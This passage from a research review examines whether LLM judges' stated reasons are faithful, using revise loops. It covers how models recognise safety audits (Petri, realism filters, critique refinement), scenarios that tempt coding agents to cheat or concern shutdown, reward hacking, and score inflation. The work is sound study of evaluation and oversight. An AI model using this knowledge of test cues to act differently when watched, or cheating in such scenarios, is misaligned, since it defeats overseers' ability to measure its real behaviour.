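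The reply is informal, though, and gives no probabilities, number of scenarios or examples. An editor allowed to drop the conflict will probably also drop the threats and lower the stakes, which make little sense without it. The result therefore suggests that the conflict, or something that disappeared with it, was necessary for the verdict. The author also wrote that the grader mentioned a moral dilemma "essentially always", but the post's list puts an artificial ethical dilemma at 37%. Presumably the author was counting contradictory instructions as a dilemma. With categories this loose, it is hard to tell which named factor the result supports. The result is moderate evidence that the grader's main complaint was close to the truth, but it is not separate evidence about the other nine.

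Several other explanations are also compatible with faithful reasons. One is that the evaluator had more reasons than it needed for its verdict, which is quite likely given that it named about six features each time.

The score may also move in jumps. A reader who had built similar tests reported that recent Claude models gave probabilities of 0.7 to 0.9 while a scenario was unrealistic and 0.1 to 0.3 once it was realistic enough, with little in between. An editor could therefore fix several real faults before the score moved, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.83 (from odds of 19 to 1 to about 5 to 1) could be substantial progress. The reader's work was unpublished and covered only a couple of environments, but Kissane and colleagues found much the same pattern when Sonnet 4.5 rated the realism of real sessions from 0 to 10. Its ratings clustered at the two extremes, and it confidently labelled some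 real sessions as tests.

The editor may also have added new signs of a test while removing old ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was both grader and editor, at least for the combined changes, and readers pointed out that models may recognise text from their own family or write in a way that resembles a test. In a comparison of six models, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that which model produced a real session explained 11.25% of the variance in how test-like it seemed. But all the judges rated sessions from Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, and they hardly treated their own family's sessions differently. A model's style can therefore affect the verdict, but not always in the direction the readers feared. To check for this effect in the 2025 loop, researchers could have the editor rewrite the real prompts too and see whether the grader then rates them as more likely to be tests.

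Finally, asking a model whether it is in an evaluation may itself suggest that it is, because users rarely ask this. The model's stated reasons could then be justifications added afterwards. Ivanov and dan_moken varied the wording and noticed no effect, but every version still asked the question. The question can't fully explain the grader's answers, because the grader was also asked it about real prompts and gave them low probabilities of being tests.

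The question could still have raised all the scores. Suppose it leads a model to start from even odds of a test, and a suspicious scenario then raises the model's estimate to 0.95. The scenario has multiplied the odds by 19. If the model had started from a 1% chance, the same scenario would have raised its estimate only to about 0.16. The named features could then be the true reasons test scenarios scored higher than real prompts, even if much of the absolute level came from the question, which the grader might never mention. A revise loop would not detect the question's influence because it is the same for every prompt.

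The protected conflict is the best-supported of these explanations because it follows from the design and fits the author's reply. The loop's failure is therefore weak evidence that the grader's reasons were unfaithful.

### Critiques at every step of an audit

The second loop builds on the auditing tool Petri, in which an auditor model simulates users and software for the target model. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute relies on it to test for sabotage. A brief called a seed instruction specifies the behaviour the auditor should test.

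Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a simple form of revision, the realism filter. A classifier checks each of the auditor's actions and, if one seems implausible, requests a rewrite before the target sees it. On Claude models, the filter reduced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%. Manually improved briefs reduced it by 21.7%, and combining the two reduced it by 47.3%.

The filter has to leave some signs of a test in place. Anthropic distinguishes task-driven cues, such as contradictory goals, from environment-driven cues, such as implausible users or inconsistent tool results. A scenario often needs its task-driven cues because they prompt the behaviour the auditor wants to observe. The contradiction that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often named was task-driven. Even permissible changes can weaken a test. When the auditor made opportunities for misbehaviour less obvious, some targets missed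 them.

Ahlqvist and colleagues went further with a method called critique refinement, which applies a revise loop to every action that the auditor takes:

1. The auditor writes a candidate for its next action, such as a user's message or the output of a tool.
2. A critic, which is an instance of the target model, reads the conversation and the candidate and advises how to make the candidate look more like real use.
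3. The auditor rewrites the candidate.
4. A selector, also an instance of the target model, compares the two versions and picks the one that looks more like real use. The winner goes into the next round.

In the main experiments, the auditor runs two rounds in each of four parallel chains, and the four winners then compete in a knockout. Each turn takes 12 calls to the auditor, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons, and an audit can last 30 turns.

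The main outcome is the realism win rate, which Kissane and colleagues had also used. A judge model compares a finished audit with a record of real use and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. It would be about 50% if the judge could not tell them apart and 0% if the judge always spotted the audit. Ahlqvist and colleagues used the target model as the judge and compared each audit with 40 real transcripts.

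| Target | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Estimated cost per audit, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 and $19.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 and $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 and $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 and $23.90 |

The rate rose for every target, but each model could still pick out the audit in most pairs. The targets also mentioned less often that they might be in a test. One of the researchers rated 65 transcripts by hand without knowing which method had produced them. When transcripts were paired by target and brief, awareness was lower with critique refinement in 31 pairs, higher in 4 and equal in 17. The researcher rated only transcripts that a judge model had flagged, and the analysis counted the others as unaware. Still, the targets brought up testing unprompted, so no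 question had suggested it to them. The revisions seem to have removed features that make a target suspicious even when nobody asks.

### What the gain says about the critiques

Adding rounds of critique raised the win rate much more than adding candidates did. In about 50 audits of Sonnet 4.6, a single chain of 16 rounds raised the rate from 9% to 34%. When the auditor instead wrote up to eight candidates without critique and the selector chose among them, the rate barely rose. An earlier version of the method, tested with up to 16 candidates, showed the same pattern. Ahlqvist and colleagues suggest that each round removes the flaws that the last critique identified, while new candidates are further samples of what the auditor would write anyway.

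Choosing among whole audits also worked less well than critique refinement. With a similar budget, the auditor could explore a median of eight branches per audit of Sonnet 4.6. The most realistic branch had a win rate of 18%, against 28% for critique refinement on the same comparisons. Ahlqvist and colleagues chose that branch using one set of comparisons and scored it on another. Using the same set for both would have given 26%, inflated by regression to the mean.

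Selection alone therefore does not explain the gain, but the content of the critiques may not explain it either. In a refinement round, the auditor also gets its earlier attempt, an instruction to push the action further towards real use and, from the second round, a record of which attempts won. It might do just as well with all of this and no critique. A generic revision arm would test that, but the study reports neither that arm nor one with swapped reasoning. Ahlqvist and colleagues did compare their method with the realism filter, but the filter rewrites only the actions it flags, uses fixed criteria and does not compare candidates side by side, so any of these could explain a difference between the two methods.

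The critiques also can't be the reasoning that produced the verdict the auditor is trying to change. The critic writes its advice before the comparison, and the selector answers immediately, with its reasoning switched off. The loop can instead test whether a model can identify which features affect its judgements.

Two alternative versions are closer to an ordinary revise loop. The model first scores how likely a candidate is to come from real use, then explains in the same conversation what would raise that score. With four rounds, one version raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 12% to 29% and the other raised it to 37%, compared with 30% for the side-by-side version. Seeing the verdict before writing the critique made no consistent difference. This may mean the critics relied on general ideas about what looks realistic, although the versions also differed in how they selected candidates.

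A test of faithfulness requires the same evaluator throughout, which using one model as target, critic, selector and judge ensures. However, that model might also reward its own taste or wording. Two checks by Ahlqvist and colleagues reduce this worry. They had GPT-5.5 judge the coding audits of Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5, and critique refinement still raised the win rate. They also stopped GPT-5.5 from giving the auditor finished drafts to copy. The win rate was 10.5% without such drafts and 8.8% with them, so copied wording probably did not produce the gain, though this check used only ten briefs.

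Swapping judges also makes self-knowledge a less likely explanation. If Opus 4.8 rates audits as more realistic after they are revised using GPT-5.5's critiques, the critiques probably describe flaws that many models can detect, though they could still be faithful to GPT-5.5's own reasoning. A target model could also misuse its role as critic and selector to leave itself a signal for recognising its tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this but did not investigate it.

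Swapping critics would test self-knowledge more directly, but Ahlqvist and colleagues did it to find out why critique refinement made audits drift from their briefs. The drift was especially strong with GPT-5.5 as the target, where a judge's score for how well audits followed their briefs fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers took the ten briefs most prone to drift and replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Adherence recovered only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. Its critiques mentioned the test's specific aim 49% of the time, compared with about 9% for GPT-5.5's.

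This shows that the auditor acted on the critiques and that their content mattered. But the finding is about how closely the audits followed their briefs. Testing for self-knowledge would require comparing the realism GPT-5.5 perceives after its own critiques with the realism it perceives after critiques by Opus 4.8.

The drift may also explain part of the gain in win rate, because an audit that abandons its purpose will look more like ordinary use, whatever the critique said. It does not explain the whole gain, since the win rate also rose on the briefs that the audits continued to follow closely. But even these audits may have changed in many ways at once. Across the study, audits became longer, more detailed and more gradual, and the simulated users applied less pressure. The share of GPT-5.5's audits that ran to the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72%. It is therefore impossible to tell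 from the gain which of the features named in the critiques mattered.

The changes in behaviour also cannot be attributed to lower awareness alone, because the content of the tests changed too. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for both Claude models and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. Part of GPT-5.5's earlier bad behaviour had been a reaction to blunt pressure, which the more realistic audits did not use.

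### Realism without any critique

Kissane and colleagues made audits considerably more realistic without using a model's reasons. They gave the Petri auditor a library of real system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), tool definitions and code. Across 50 audits in five scenarios that tempted a coding agent to cheat, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was auditor, target and judge. These figures are not directly comparable with those for critique refinement, because the models, scenarios and real transcripts were different. But because realism can improve this much without the judge's reasons, a higher win rate is not enough to show that a critique identified the right flaws.

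Ahlqvist and colleagues found something similar when they ran the target inside real coding software, such as Claude Code, instead of having the auditor imitate it. Without any critiques, this raised the win rate in coding audits from 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6. Adding four rounds of critique produced the highest rate on all five targets. On GPT-5.5, for example, the win rate was 3% with the real software alone and 9% with both. The critique rounds evidently added something the real software did not, though the gain could still have come from the extra rewriting. When the audits recreated ordinary coding tasks, combining the two methods was not consistently better than using the stronger one alone.

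Real materials helped less when the task looked like a test. In a higher-stakes scenario about shutting down the target, Kissane and colleagues found a win rate near 0% even with the library. A more detailed and plausible brief raised the rate to 15.0%, and then adding the library raised it to 19.3%. This fits the 2025 loop, in which the editor could change what surrounded the scenario's central conflict but not the conflict itself. It also makes it more believable that the grader was right to blame that conflict.

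In one of the cheating scenarios, Kissane and colleagues also counted how often the judge's reasoning cited each of four flaws when it correctly identified the audit. With real materials, it cited a "too clean" transcript much less often, and unrealistic users and artificial pressure somewhat less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a richer environment was harder for the auditor to keep track of.

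This reverses the revise loop, since the researchers changed the text without using the judge's reasons and then checked whether the reasons changed. The reasons changed in a sensible direction, which suggests that the judge's complaints were at least partly correct. This is weaker evidence that the complaints were faithful, because a judge that describes transcripts accurately would stop calling them too clean once they became messier, even if cleanness had never affected its choice.

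## Loops compared with revision without the evaluator's reasoning

In the realism loops, a gain could have come from the critique or simply from rewriting. Some loops on more ordinary tasks, such as answering questions and drafting patents, separate the two by having the same editor also revise without the evaluator's feedback. These loops differ in who scores the revised text, so they do not all test the same thing.

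### Who scores the revision

To score a revision, researchers can use an independent check, such as a program, an answer key or a person, or they can use the evaluator that gave the feedback. An independent check shows whether the feedback was correct, or at least useful. A test of faithfulness needs a score from the same evaluator, because it has to show whether the feedback tracked that evaluator's scoring.

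A revision's effect on the evaluator's score can differ from its effect on the essay's quality. Suppose an evaluator marks an essay down for British spelling and gives that as its reason. Switching to American spelling raises the score, but a teacher who accepts both spellings sees no improvement. If the stated reason is weak evidence but the essay actually lost points for its length, better sources improve the essay without raising the score.

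Kumar and colleagues scored revisions mostly with programs, and *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a separate model. In *REFINEBENCH* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *Vibe Patenting* (Koike-Akino, Blaykhman and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator that gave the feedback also scored the revision.

| Study | Source of the feedback | Scorer of the revision | Generic revision arm | What a gain from feedback shows |
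|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | A model judge, or a program | A program or answer key | Yes | The feedback was correct enough to help |
| Zhang and colleagues | One of two model judges | A larger model | No | Feedback and revising together helped |
| Lee and colleagues | GPT-4.1 with a checklist | GPT-4.1 with the same checklist | Yes | The editor could repair what GPT-4.1 had failed |
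| Koike-Akino and colleagues | A model judge | The same judge | Yes | The feedback tracked the judge's score |

### Feedback checked by a program

Kumar and colleagues ran their largest loop on IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a length limit or a required keyword. Two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses that had to meet 1,664 of these requirements in total. Each model then revised its own responses under five conditions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge.

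| What the editor received | Constraints passed | Constraints broken by revising |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, before any revision | 84% | |
| Report from a judge that saw only the response | 70% | 331 |
| Labels of failed constraints, from a judge that also saw the instruction | 85% | 78 |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 87% | 56 |
| Free-text report from a judge that also saw the instruction | 88% | 64 |
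| Perfect list of failed constraints, from the checking program | 90% | 13 |

With no report, the editor could still check its work against the original instruction. It fixed 98 constraints and broke 56. With a report from the judge that had not seen the instruction, it fixed 90 but broke 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of those 331. This could happen if, for example, an instruction required text without capital letters and the judge, not having seen it, reported the missing capitals as a mistake. The judge had not mentioned the other 146, which the editor broke while changing something else.

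Judges in practice usually see at least part of the task, so Kumar and colleagues also tried a milder version in which the judge saw the user's request without any of its requirements on format, length or wording, as if those were in a separate system prompt. Revising based on this judge's reports still lowered the pass rate by 8.0 percentage points, leaving it 13.9 points below bare revision.

Showing the judge the instruction removed the harm, but it is much less clear that using the resulting report was better than using no report. On the full set, revising with the report beat a bare instruction to revise by 1.3 points. On a subset of 300 responses, revising with the report gained 4.8 points in the first round, less than the 5.9 gained with the bare instruction.

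Repeating the loop on that subset increased the contrast. With the judge that had not seen the instruction, the pass rate fell from 85.1% to 73.1%, then to 70.6% and 68.3%. With the judge that had seen it, the rate rose by 4.8, 2.5 and 0.2 points, to about 92.6%. Bare revision ended at 89.9% and the perfect list at 93.1%. After three rounds, the judge that had seen the instruction beat bare revision only when it was asked three times and its answers were pooled. When it was asked once, the pass rate ended at 87.4%.

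The choice of judge also mattered. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini as the judge, reports written without the relevant material again made instruction following and question answering worse, and probably arithmetic too. Reports written with the material improved all three, by 7.1, 15.7 and 5.7 points respectively, whereas the corresponding Gemini reports had barely improved question answering or arithmetic.

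The measurements are more secure than the theory behind them. Kumar and colleagues derived their predictions from cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves, and privately recorded 83 testable claims before running the experiments. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction and 32 met their numerical threshold. The five conditions did not rank as expected, but two other predictions held: uninformed reports did worse than no report, and the pass rate fell every round. They now favour the explanation that harm depends on the share of complaints that are false. This remains tentative because they formed it after seeing the IFEval results and then tested it on two datasets with only three conditions each.

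The uninformed judge's complaints were often wrong, but they could still have been its real grounds for rejecting the responses, so these results don't show that its reasons were unfaithful. The editor evidently acted on many of the complaints. If the same judge had re-scored the revisions, it might therefore have scored the damaged responses higher than the originals, and the 14-point fall might have looked like a success. A program that checks constraints cannot determine whether the judge would have preferred the revisions.

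### A separate model as the grader

Zhang and colleagues tested one round of revision on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric of weighted criteria. The procedure kept the rubric away from the editor:

1. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B or Llama-3.1-8B, answers the question.
2. A judge reads the question, answer and rubric, and picks one to three codes from a fixed list of eight, such as "verify facts" or "cover all parts".
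3. In a new call without the rubric, the judge turns those codes into concrete feedback.
4. The small model revises its answer once.
5. GPT-OSS-120B, which took no part in the earlier steps, scores the revision against each criterion.

The average score rose in all eight combinations of editor, judge and subject, by between 1.1 and 22.8 points out of 100. But these gains were measured against the unrevised answer, so they include any improvement the small model would have made by simply trying to improve its work.

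A second attempt from scratch would probably not have produced the gain, because in a separate experiment the average score of several fresh answers stayed close to the score of a single one. Rereading the first answer with an instruction to improve it still might have. With the same editor and questions, feedback from Qwen3-30B always led to larger gains than feedback from GPT-OSS-20B. Revising alone would not depend on the judge, so the content of the feedback must have mattered. However, both judges were much larger than the editors and could simply have supplied facts that the editors lacked.

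The result shows that the judges could help a weaker model. It provides little evidence about faithfulness, because the judges gave no scores in this procedure for their feedback to explain.

When Zhang and colleagues used judges to train models, the judges' usefulness also did not always match their accuracy. In 10 of 16 comparisons, judges that rated each criterion from 0 to 10 produced better models than judges that answered true or false, although their verdicts were not consistently more accurate. Asking for the verdict before the critique gave the best average result in 12 of the 16 settings. It also made the critiques more consistent with the verdicts in seven of eight comparisons, but a match between reasons and score is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

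Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, trained a model to take one criterion at a time and produce a score, a reason, a suggested edit and a rewritten answer. GPT-5 then scored the answers before and after rewriting, and rated 73.17% of them as improved and 93.28% as no worse. These percentages compare the rewrite with the original answer, so they include any effect that rewriting would have had without feedback. GPT-5 is also only partly independent, because it wrote the examples from which the model learned to score and revise. Higher scores from GPT-5 may mainly show that the model had learned GPT-5's standards. Because the trained model wrote both the suggestion and the rewrite, it is also hard to tell whether the suggestion affected the rewrite.

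### Telling the editor exactly what failed

In Lee and colleagues' loop, the factors that determine the score are known. Their benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, from bar exam essays to mathematics, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. GPT-4.1 checks each answer against the list, and the answer passes only if it satisfies every item. The failed items are therefore, by definition, the reasons an answer fails. If an editor receives those items and the revised answer still fails, unfaithful feedback cannot be the cause.

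The editors had four chances to revise. In one arm they received the items their last answer had failed, and in the other they received no feedback. The table shows the percentage of answers that passed for five of the 34 models studied.

| Editor | First answer | Four rounds, no feedback | One round, failed items given | Four rounds, failed items given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
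| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.9 | 44.9 | 70.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

The best editors of 2025 could repair nearly everything once they knew what was wrong, but they needed several rounds. Even with exact feedback, a one-round loop with GPT-4o as editor would have left more than half of the answers failing. With Llama-3.1-8B, most would still have failed after four rounds. Passing every item is a strict standard, and a graded score would have registered partial repairs. Still, a revise loop with a weak editor can easily give a false failure. More rounds may not fix this. The editors in *Feedback Friction* levelled off below what their feedback should have allowed, and sampling answers differently reduced the problem but did not remove it.

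Lee and colleagues also gave editors only half of the checklist items as feedback. The editors dealt well with those items but made little progress on the rest. This is reassuring for a revise loop because it suggests that editors mostly improve what the feedback points out, at least when they can't find the other faults themselves.

In a more troubling variation, Lee and colleagues gave two models the complete checklist, apparently without marking which items the last answer had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pass rate was 31.3% without feedback, 75.8% with the complete checklist and 94.7% with the failed items. For Llama-3.1-70B, the corresponding rates were 4.6%, 48.2% and 69.7%. Knowing the criteria alone gave both models about two-thirds or more of the benefit of being told which items had failed.

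An evaluator's reasoning can reveal its criteria in the same way. Suppose an evaluator discusses evidence, structure and tone in its report on an essay because its rubric lists them. An editor who learns from the report what the evaluator looks for can raise the score, even if the evaluator is wrong about which of the three lowered it.

The checklist loop also doesn't show how GPT-4.1 reached each yes or no. If it failed an answer on "explains the legal test correctly" because the explanation was short, the feedback would still identify the failed item but not the real reason it failed. Checking whether the evaluator's written reasoning about an item is faithful would require a separate test.

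### Patent drafts scored again by the same judge

Koike-Akino and colleagues at a Mitsubishi Electric research laboratory built the loop closest to a faithfulness test. GPT-5.6 Sol turned technical reports into patent drafts. A model judge then scored each draft from 1 to 10 on five dimensions: resistance to patent office objections, strength of claims, strength of technical disclosure, figures, and readiness for filing. The judge's instructions required it to finish its analysis before scoring. It also wrote a report listing problems and recommending revisions.

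The editor revised the draft with the judge's report in one arm and without it in the other. The two prompts otherwise differed only in a few closing words that told the editor to follow the report. The judge assessed each draft in five separate runs, and the researchers averaged the scores. They ran the loop for nine inventions at two settings of the drafting model, Instant and Extra-High, which differ in how long the model reasons.

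| Editor's setting | First draft | Round 4, generic revision | Round 4, with the judge's report | Extra gain with the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | 5.43 | 6.33 | 6.71 | 0.38 |
| Extra-High | 6.26 | 6.73 | 7.18 | 0.45 |

Generic revision produced 0.90 of the 1.28 points gained on the Instant setting, or 70%, and 0.47 of the 0.92 points gained on Extra-High, or 51%. Without this control, the judge's report would have seemed two to three times as effective as it was. Generic revision helped most in the early rounds and then levelled off, whereas revision with the report was still raising scores in round 4. A control that runs for only one round could therefore give a different estimate of the report's effect.

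The extra gain of about 0.4 points is probably more than noise in the judge's scoring. Repeated scores of the same draft on one dimension mostly had a standard deviation below 0.5. Averaged over five runs and nine inventions, this variation contributes only about 0.1 to the uncertainty of a difference between arms. But the editor's output also varies from run to run, and with only nine inventions, a few lucky revisions could affect the result. Koike-Akino and colleagues give no uncertainty interval for the difference. The gain did appear at both settings, which is some reassurance.

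The result is therefore moderate evidence that the reports contained something that the judge's scores depended on. It is weaker evidence that they gave the real reasons for a particular draft's score. The reports set out scores and rationales on every dimension, so the editor could have learned the judge's general standards from them, much as the models with the complete checklist did. The reports may also have made points that any patent specialist would make.

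Revising with reports about other inventions would test how much of the effect came from general standards. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a design that includes this kind of swapped reasoning as a control, along with a stock critique that is the same for every text. The stock critique gives the editor something to follow but contains no information about the text or the critic's standards.

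#### What a patent attorney thought

Koike-Akino and colleagues also asked a patent attorney to score drafts on the same five dimensions, which gave 22 matched pairs of scores. The judge's overall scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the attorney's but were 1.85 points higher on average. Agreement varied widely between dimensions. The correlation was 0.83 for figures, although the judge's scores averaged 2.61 points higher. For the strength of the claims, the average scores were almost identical but the correlation was only 0.10, so the judge was poor at identifying the drafts with stronger claims. The correlation was 0.04 for resistance to the patent office's objections.

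Agreement with an attorney measures accuracy, not faithfulness. The attorney's scores are relevant to whether the loop is useful, but the evidence is limited because there was only one attorney and the study does not report how the attorney's scores changed across revisions. The drafts may have improved by less than the judge's scores suggest, or only on some dimensions.

A model judge can agree with a person about which version is better but disagree about how much better it is. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a person and a model judge compared 20 pieces of source code, reconstructed from compiled programs, before and after a model had tidied them. Both preferred the tidied version in at least 18 cases, but the judge rated the improvement 2.8 times as large as the person did. They disagreed mostly about how bad the untidied code was. Because only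 one person rated the code, it is unclear whose ratings were more accurate.

### What revision does without feedback

The effect of generic revision varied so much between tasks that no standard allowance for it would work.

| Task | Scorer | Before | After generic revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Program | 84% | 87% |
| Question answering | Text matching, then a small model | 77% | 74% |
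| Arithmetic problems | Answer key | 88% | 69% |
| Checklist problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Same evaluator | 29.5% | 31.3% |
| Patent drafts, Instant | Same evaluator | 5.43 | 6.33 |
| Patent drafts, Extra-High | Same evaluator | 6.26 | 6.73 |

The first three rows come from Kumar and colleagues and cover one round. The drop on question answering was within noise, but on arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B changed 69 of its 265 correct solutions to incorrect ones when told only to revise. Kumar and colleagues suggest that an editor can check a response by rereading the instruction it was meant to follow, whereas a finished calculation gives the editor nothing new to check against, so it takes the request to revise as a hint that the answer is wrong. They present this as an interpretation and did not test it.

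When revision without the evaluator's reasoning does harm, using it as the only baseline can make the reasoning look more useful than it is. On arithmetic, revising with reports from a judge that had not seen the problem lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, while revising without any report lowered it by 19.3. The reports therefore appear to add 15.6 points, even though accuracy fell when they were used. A revise loop with the same evaluator as scorer could have the same problem, so it needs the unchanged text as a second baseline.

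The arms also differed in how much the editor revised. In Kumar's loops, the editor left a response alone if the judge reported no fault, but a bare instruction to revise applied to every response. With the perfect list, the editor changed only 236 of the 1,080 IFEval responses. A good report was therefore useful partly because the editor could use it to tell when to stop. In the study by Lee and colleagues, editors without feedback could decide that an answer was finished, and on average they did so after three or four turns. This may partly explain why their scores hardly changed. A test of faithfulness would be fairer if both arms revised the same texts the same number of times.

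Generic revision also changes different things from revision with feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model classify the edits in their study and found that feedback shifted them from style towards facts, completeness and logic. The two kinds of revision could therefore raise a score by the same amount for quite different reasons, leaving no difference between the arms' averages.

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) tested small models that repair their own programs. The models solved as many tasks when given their failed code and facts from running it as when they started from scratch with the same budget, but not exactly the same tasks. Some of this difference is expected, since two sets of fresh attempts would also succeed on somewhat different tasks. To tell whether the feedback also had an effect, a researcher would have to run each arm several times on every text and check whether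 particular texts consistently gain more from the evaluator's reasoning.

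## Loops that raise the score while quality falls

A revision loop can raise the evaluator's score while the text gets worse. Researchers call it reward hacking when a score rises without any improvement in what it should measure. Critique refinement had a related problem when audits drifted away from what they were meant to test.

An evaluator's reasoning may be faithful even when revisions raise the score and lower the quality. Suppose it criticizes an essay for lacking reflection, an editor adds two trite sentences about what the writer learned, and the score rises. The evaluator gave the higher score for the reflection it had identified as missing. Falling quality undermines the test only if something other than the stated reasons raised the score.

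### One model as author and judge

Pan and colleagues gave the first controlled demonstration, using 23 personal essays from college applications. One model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, served as both author and judge under different instructions. Each run lasted five rounds. In each round, the judge wrote feedback and gave scores from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, plus an overall score. The author then rewrote the essay using the feedback and scores.

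Three human annotators also scored every version with the same rubric, and no annotator saw more than one essay from the same run. An "offline" judge, a fresh instance of the same model, scored each version without seeing the conversation. Its scores were not shown to the author.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human annotators gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. Conventions was the only criterion on which both the humans and the judge in the loop saw steady improvement. On the other criteria, human scores levelled off after one round or fell in later ones.

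GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but the gap was smaller and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem. Two models are weak evidence for a trend, and both are now several generations old.

The researchers also varied how many past rounds each role could see, either one or three. This gave four settings and 92 runs per model. When GPT-3.5's author and judge saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, more so with three rounds than with one. When one role saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The divergence therefore seemed to depend more on whether the two roles shared the same context than on how much context they had.

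Pan and colleagues hypothesize that a growing shared conversation outweighs the short instructions that distinguish the author from the judge, so both start to misread the rubric in the same way. But a judge that sees three rounds has the same amount of history whether its author sees three or one, so the judge's history alone can't explain the inflation. With 23 essays per setting, a gap could also lose statistical significance by chance. Comparing the gaps directly would give firmer evidence.

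### A poor standard or a shared drift

When the score rises while quality falls, the judge's reasoning may have faithfully conveyed a poor standard, which the author then met. Or the author and judge may have drifted together through their shared context, so that the score would have risen almost regardless of the content of the feedback. A revise loop should count the reasoning as faithful only in the first case.

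Three changes to the loop would help to separate these readings.

| Change to the loop | If the reasoning conveyed a poor standard | If author and judge drifted together | Result in the essay study |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fresh judge scores the essays | Scores are as high as the original judge's | Scores stay closer to the human ones | Close to the human scores |
| A different model is the author | Scores still rise | Scores rise less | Not tested |
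| The author receives only scores | Scores rise less | Scores rise about as much | Not tested |

The fresh judge's results support the drift interpretation for GPT-3.5. If the model had a stable preference for the kind of essay the loop produced, a fresh instance should have shared it. Results from the settings with unequal context also support this interpretation.

This doesn't prove that the feedback had no effect. The judge's standard may have shifted during the conversation, and its feedback may have shifted with it. The reasoning would then have been faithful to a standard that existed only in that conversation. Giving the author only scores would help settle this, but Pan and colleagues always gave both text and scores, and they never used different models as author and judge.

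One of their published runs with GPT-3.5 shows how hard it is to tell the readings apart using only one essay. The judge's feedback was to reflect more deeply on how leading a school team had shaped the writer. The author added two general sentences about trust and motivation and slightly reworded the opening. The depth score rose from 7 to 9, which looks like faithful reasoning with a low standard. But the scores for style and details also rose by a point each.

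The judge's next feedback contained only praise, and the author returned the essay unchanged. The judge then repeated its praise word for word, added a complaint about missing details, and cut the details score from 9 to 7 and the depth score from 9 to 8. Since a score can fall by two points when the text hasn't changed, a two-point rise on one essay is weak evidence that the essay improved. The repetition also suggests that the judge was partly copying its earlier feedback instead of assessing the essay again.

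### Fresh judges and different authors

Later studies have changed the judge's context or the author, though usually for other purposes. The clearest case of faithful feedback about a questionable standard comes from medicine. In *Verification Turns Capability Gaps into Routing Decisions* (Fatehi, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026), a small model, Gemma-3-4B, wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked each note, and the small model revised it until the note passed or the rounds ran out.

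Of the 183 notes that went through more than one round, 176 gained on the judge's measure of completeness, and the average gain was 17.3 points out of 100. But 165 moved further from the wording of the reference notes. The judge measured completeness by checking which key facts from the conversation appeared in the note, and its feedback listed the missing ones, so the feedback was almost guaranteed to be faithful. This measure rewarded exhaustive lists, and the reference notes, which were selective, averaged only 82.5% on it.

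Shared drift is unlikely to explain this, because the author and judge were different models and the judge's prompts apparently contained the conversation and the current note but no earlier drafts. It is less clear that quality fell, because overlap in wording is a crude measure. The small model had trained on similar reference notes, so almost any revision might have moved its notes away from them. The judge's count of critical fabrications fell from 26 to 6 over five rounds, which would be a real improvement if the count was accurate.

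*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) kept one model as both reviewer and editor but showed the reviewer only the current version of each paper. Qwen3.6-35B reviewed and edited 984 conference submissions over ten rounds, with instructions to make only cosmetic changes. Scores rose for 36% of the papers and fell for 22%. When the model repeatedly reviewed the unedited papers, scores rose for 27% and fell for 28%, so the editing had a real but small effect. Allowing the editor to fabricate evidence did no better, with scores rising for 36% and falling for 28%.

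That small effect fits the finding that a fresh judge's scores are harder to inflate, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Hatzel and colleagues also had no human reviewers score the edited papers, and some of the clarifications may have improved them.

Scores can rise alongside real repairs. In *LLM-REVal*, the average score of low-scoring machine-written papers rose from 5.79 to 6.09 after revision in response to a model's reviews. Human checkers then examined 174 complaints that editing could address and found improvements on 81 of them, or 46.55%. Some of the rise may be regression to the mean, since the researchers revised only papers with low first scores. Checking each complaint separately still shows which of the reviewer's reasons the editor acted on. Linking those repairs to changes in the score would make the check closer to a test of faithfulness.

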